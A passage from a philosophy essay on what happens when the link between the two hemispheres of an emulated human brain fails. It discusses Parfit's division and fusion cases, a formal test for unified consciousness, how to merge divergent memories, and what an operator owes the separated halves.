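Ten seconds is long enough for the halves to do different things. Suppose the phone rings. The left half answers it in its copy of the flat, while the right half, which can't speak, knocks over a cup in the other copy. When the link returns, there are two versions of the flat, and the software has to keep one or combine them. It would probably discard the undelivered spikes, because delivering 2 billion of them at once might cause something like a seizure, and delivering them ten seconds late would mix old signals with new ones. Each half would then have to learn what the other had done through ordinary signals.

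By then each half has its own brainstem, body and world, so most of the models of permanent division would count two subjects, if a subject can last as little as ten seconds. After a day, the halves are much harder to dismiss as too short-lived, because each has slept, its synapses have changed, and it may have made plans.

### A formal test for when one becomes two

*Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (Sendall, 2026), a philosophy preprint, proposes a more exact test. Its main example is a system falling into a black hole, where signals from the part already inside can't get back out. The test also applies to networks whose links are too slow or lose too many messages.

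The test starts from a theory of consciousness that ties unity to signals going back and forth within a limited window of time, τ. Sendall defines a *kernel* as a smallest set of parts that meets the theory's conditions for a unified subject and in which every part can affect every other. If Λ is the longest round trip between any two of its parts, the kernel survives as long as

Λ ≤ τ.

A round trip between Ruth's hemispheres normally takes 20 milliseconds. If the link fails for 50 milliseconds and the software delivers the messages late, it takes up to 70. Sendall puts the window for living brains at roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds, so a kernel that needs both of Ruth's hemispheres would survive the shortest failure but not the other two. With the 50-millisecond window that Bennett sometimes uses, it wouldn't survive any of them.

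Sendall also distinguishes three ways a system can become unified again. If both of Ruth's halves kept running with their own kernels, reconnecting them would be fusion. If one half kept running while the other stopped, the running half's kernel would grow again. If both stopped, there would be no kernel for a while and then a new one. But this last description assumes that the window is measured by a physical clock, as it is in the preprint; in simulated time, Ruth's pause has no length.

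The formalism assumes much of what one would want to know, because a theory of consciousness has to supply both the length of the window and the conditions for being a subject. The test doesn't apply to theories that don't tie unity to quick two-way signals. Sendall also states that the results don't settle identity or survival.

Counting kernels also might not show that the link's failure had divided anybody. A kernel is a *smallest* set of parts that qualifies, and hemispherectomy patients suggest that one hemisphere is enough. If so, each of Ruth's hemispheres would contain a kernel even while the link was working, and there would be at least two kernels both before and after it failed. Integrated information theory avoids this problem with its exclusion rule, but Sendall's definition has no such rule.

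Sendall points out that a system's being unified after reconnection doesn't show that it was unified throughout, and this holds however a kernel is defined. If Ruth said after the link came back that she had been one person all along, her report would be poor evidence about the time the link was down.

### Parfit's physics exam

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asks what such a temporary division would be like. He imagines that his two hemispheres have the same abilities and that he can block communication between them by raising an eyebrow. He has fifteen minutes left in a physics exam and can think of two ways to answer the last question. He divides his mind for ten minutes, tries one method with each hand, then reunites his mind and writes out the better answer.

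In each stream of consciousness, he loses half his visual field and control of one arm. He can see his other hand writing, but has to look at the paper to find out how the other calculation is going, as he would with a neighbour's. He expects that when he reunites his mind, he will remember doing both calculations, and that while doing each he was unaware of the other.

Parfit thinks it is most plausible that only one person sat the exam. The alternative is that there were three, two of whom lived for ten minutes and wrongly believed that they were Derek Parfit. But he denies that there is any deep fact about how many people there were. On his view, "one person with a divided mind" and "two people sharing a body" are two descriptions of the same events. The experiences in each stream belong together because there is a single state of awareness of them. A shared owner can't explain this unity,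 since both streams have the same owner.

Some of the support for this story is weaker than Parfit believed. He calls it a fact that people with disconnected hemispheres have two streams of consciousness, but the 2020 joint review found the evidence inconclusive. The hemispheres might also reunite less smoothly than he imagined. People who held an object while their left hemisphere was asleep in a Wada test could later pick it out but not name it. Parfit might similarly find that he could write out both calculations but describe only one.

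Ruth's ten-second failure is close to Parfit's exam case. A day-long failure is harder to judge. Parfit counts one person in the exam because the mind soon reunites and there is only one body. After a day apart, each of Ruth's halves has had its own body, and a day hardly counts as "soon."

### Does it matter whether either half is Ruth?

If the link never came back, Ruth's case would be more like another of Parfit's stories, in which surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different brother's body. Both people wake up believing that they are Parfit, with his memories and character. They can't both be him, and nothing favours one over the other. The same is true of two copies that each run one hemisphere of an emulation. Parfit concludes that the best description is that neither person is him, but that this hardly matters. He would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded,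 and he argues that a second success can't turn that into a failure.

He puts the idea as a formula:

PI = R + U.

Parfit treats personal identity as psychological connection and continuity (R) plus uniqueness (U). R consists of the links of memory, intention and character between a person now and a person later. U holds when a person has R with only one later person. Division removes U but leaves R intact, and Parfit thinks nearly all the value of personal identity comes from R.

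*Personal identity and division* (Speaks, 2018) gives a simple argument for this. Suppose that you can survive an accident only if surgeons transplant your hemispheres, and that each transplant has a 60% chance of working. If they try both, the chance that at least one works is 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), but the chance that exactly one works is 48% (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Someone who cared about identity above all should ask them to try only one, for a 60% chance, but hardly anyone would choose that.

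Other philosophers have tried to keep identity at the centre, and their views have different implications for Ruth.

David Lewis held that two people share the body even before the division. If so, two people probably lived as Ruth all along, and they differ only in how they spent the day the link was down. Parfit calls the proposal elegant but doesn't think it solves the problem. Oddly, the proposal also makes the number of people in Ruth's flat on Monday depend on whether a cable fails on Tuesday.

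Bernard Williams held that whether a future person is you can depend only on the relation between the two of you, not on what happens to anybody else. A copying machine could always make two copies, and they couldn't both be you, so he concluded that even a single copy wouldn't be you. He thought identity requires physical continuity. On this view, Ruth was never the woman whose brain the engineers scanned. It also suggests that stopping and restarting her machines is safer than reloading her from a file, since an operator could load the file twice.

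Someone who believes in souls could say that Ruth's soul stays with one half. But both halves would sincerely claim to have it, and neither they nor anyone else could find out which was right.

Parfit's view is the most useful for an operator because it depends on things engineers could partly check, such as which memories and intentions each half still has. It is also hard to believe. Parfit himself admits he might fear a machine that destroyed his body and built a replica on Mars, although he thinks the fear would be irrational.

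### Merging two sets of memories

Reconnecting Ruth's hemispheres takes little merging, because only the machine running each hemisphere has changed the synapses inside it. The software can leave those synapses as they are and resume passing messages between the hemispheres. The main conflicts are in the brainstem, the body and the flat, which both machines hold. The synapses that receive callosal fibres may also have weakened during a day without input, so signals across the midline might at first have less effect than before.

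The case is harder if each machine holds a complete copy of Ruth, so that either can carry on alone, and both run for a day. Every synapse then has two values, and averaging them to merge the copies can destroy what both learned.

Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 1. A tune reaches it through one synapse and a smell through another, each with a starting strength of 0.2. During the day, copy A learns to recognise the tune and copy B learns to recognise the smell.

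| | Tune synapse | Smell synapse | What makes the neuron fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 0.2 | 0.2 | Neither |
| Copy A after a day | 1.0 | 0.2 | The tune |
| Copy B after a day | 0.2 | 1.0 | The smell |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | Only the two together |
| Starting value plus both changes | 1.0 | 1.0 | Either one |

The averaged neuron has forgotten both. It now responds only to the tune and the smell together, a combination that neither copy ever met.

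Adding up the changes works better here, but it requires a saved state from before the split. If both copies had learned the tune, though, the sum would be 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the neuron would fire when little more than half of the usual signal arrived, so tunes that merely resembled the right one might set it off. Real memories also involve many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many memories, so a change that helps one memory may damage another. The two copies might also have grown or lost different connections. Their momentary activity can't be averaged either. If a neuron is about to fire in one copy and has just fired in the other, the average of the two voltages may be that of a neuron doing neither.

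Engineers could instead keep one copy and feed it the sights and sounds recorded during the other's day. It would learn from them in the ordinary way, so engineers would not have to calculate changes to its synapses. But its reactions would be its own, and it would remember the other copy's day without having made the other copy's decisions. The day would also be experienced twice, once by each copy.

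Parfit also discusses fusion, but not how it could be engineered. He imagines two people whose bodies grow together while they are unconscious. The person who wakes up remembers both lives. Compatible wishes survive, so a man who plans to visit Venice and one who plans to visit Padua become a man who plans to visit both. Opposite wishes cancel out. If a socialist who loves Wagner fuses with a conservative who hates him, the result is "a tone-deaf floating voter". Parfit thinks that fusion isn't the same as death, and that how good or bad it is depends on how much of you remains and whether you would welcome the changes. The two copies of Ruth share their whole past except for one day, so they would lose little in a good merger. The synapse example shows how they could lose much more than that day in a bad one.

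### The Hogan twins and Watanabe's proposal

No two people have ever fused. The nearest living case is the Hogan twins, Krista and Tatiana, born in Canada in 2006. A bridge of tissue between their brains seems to let them share some sensations, but those around them treat them as two people.

Most of the evidence for shared sensations is informal, so it isn't clear how much information crosses the bridge. If the reports are right, the twins are good evidence that a link between two brains can carry sensory information without merging two subjects. They are weaker evidence about reconnection because their brains have been joined since before birth. Ruth's halves spent years as one brain, and each has millions of connections that developed to work with the other. Restoring those connections would probably unify her much more than the bridge unifies the twins.

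The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed deliberately joining a hemisphere to a machine, as a way to upload a person. Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* describes the steps and counts the minds after each:

1. Surgeons separate the patient's hemispheres and place electrodes across the cut, which connect each one to its own artificial hemisphere. There are now two minds, each half biological and half artificial.
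2. The two artificial hemispheres are joined to each other. There are now three minds: one in each biological hemisphere, and one in the machine.
3. If surgeons also reconnect the biological hemispheres, there are two.

The post compares this with identical twinning, in which an early embryo splits in two. It suggests that whether the patient survives has no clear answer, but that what matters to the patient might be preserved.

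The count assumes that each hemisphere is enough for a mind and that a good enough link makes two minds one. The Hogan twins are a reason to be careful about the second assumption. Another problem is that the proposal's artificial hemispheres start out empty. A callosum carries the hemispheres' current activity, but it doesn't copy the synapses that store one hemisphere's childhood memories. The machine would have to learn the patient's memories gradually, as he recalled them, and might miss any he never recalled. Ruth's halves have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because restoring the link lets each half ask about the other's day but doesn't give it the other's memories of that day.

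### What an operator owes the two halves

Pausing the emulation is the safest response to a broken link, because nobody divides and so nobody has to be merged or deleted. Parfit discusses a "day-person", a being that exists only while its stream of consciousness is unbroken and so dies when it falls asleep. He thinks this concept is unimportant, because people plainly survive a night's sleep. A paused emulation, unlike a sleeping brain, has no activity at all, so anyone who thinks survival requires some continuing activity could still object. But Ruth would resume with every memory and intention she had before the pause.

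The main danger of a pause is that nothing guarantees it will end. If the operator goes bankrupt while the link is down, Ruth may never run again. If the link stays down for a long time, engineers could shorten the pause by copying the saved state of one half, perhaps a petabyte of data, and carrying it to the building that houses the other.

Rolling back means returning both halves to the moment before the link failed and discarding what they did since. Parfit compares losing a short stretch of life to taking a sleeping pill that erases the last half-hour before sleep. A ten-second rollback seems no worse than this. A rollback of a day would take away things each half cared about, and if the halves are separate subjects, it might end both of them. Parfit's reasoning suggests that the loss grows with time. He says that being survived by a replica who had lived separately for ten minutes would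 be almost as good as ordinary survival, but that it would be much worse if the replica had lived separately for forty years.

A rollback also doesn't undo any pain that one half felt during the day, even if nobody remembers it. Rerunning the day with the same inputs might add to the suffering, if Bostrom is right to count repeated experiences separately. Kent (2019) raises the same question in *Replication Ethics* about whole emulated lives, repeated in series or in parallel. An operator who doesn't know whether repeated pain counts separately has a reason not to rerun a painful day.

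Merging is usually better than rolling back, because it can keep what both halves did. Philosophical views differ on whether merging ends anyone's existence. On Parfit's view, the woman who resulted would preserve almost everything that matters in the survival of each half of Ruth. On Lewis's view, two people would go back to sharing one life. Someone who thinks that identity is what matters, and that two subjects can't both be the one that results, might say that at least one of them has died. The operator can't settle this question, but could save both halves before trying to merge them, so that a failed merger could be reversed.

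After a day, the operator should ask the halves what they want, and the right half would need its own way to answer. If one refused to merge, the operator could give each half a copy of the other half from before the failure, which would produce two whole people. That would avoid forcing a merger on anybody, but the two women would have to share a flat, a job and a set of friends.

It would be better to ask Ruth before the link fails. Parfit points out that someone about to divide can form intentions that both resulting people will inherit. Ruth could decide that neither half should sign anything or end a friendship during a failure, that each should keep a diary, and that both should merge if the link returns within a week. Either half could change its mind, but people can also change their minds about plans they made the day before.
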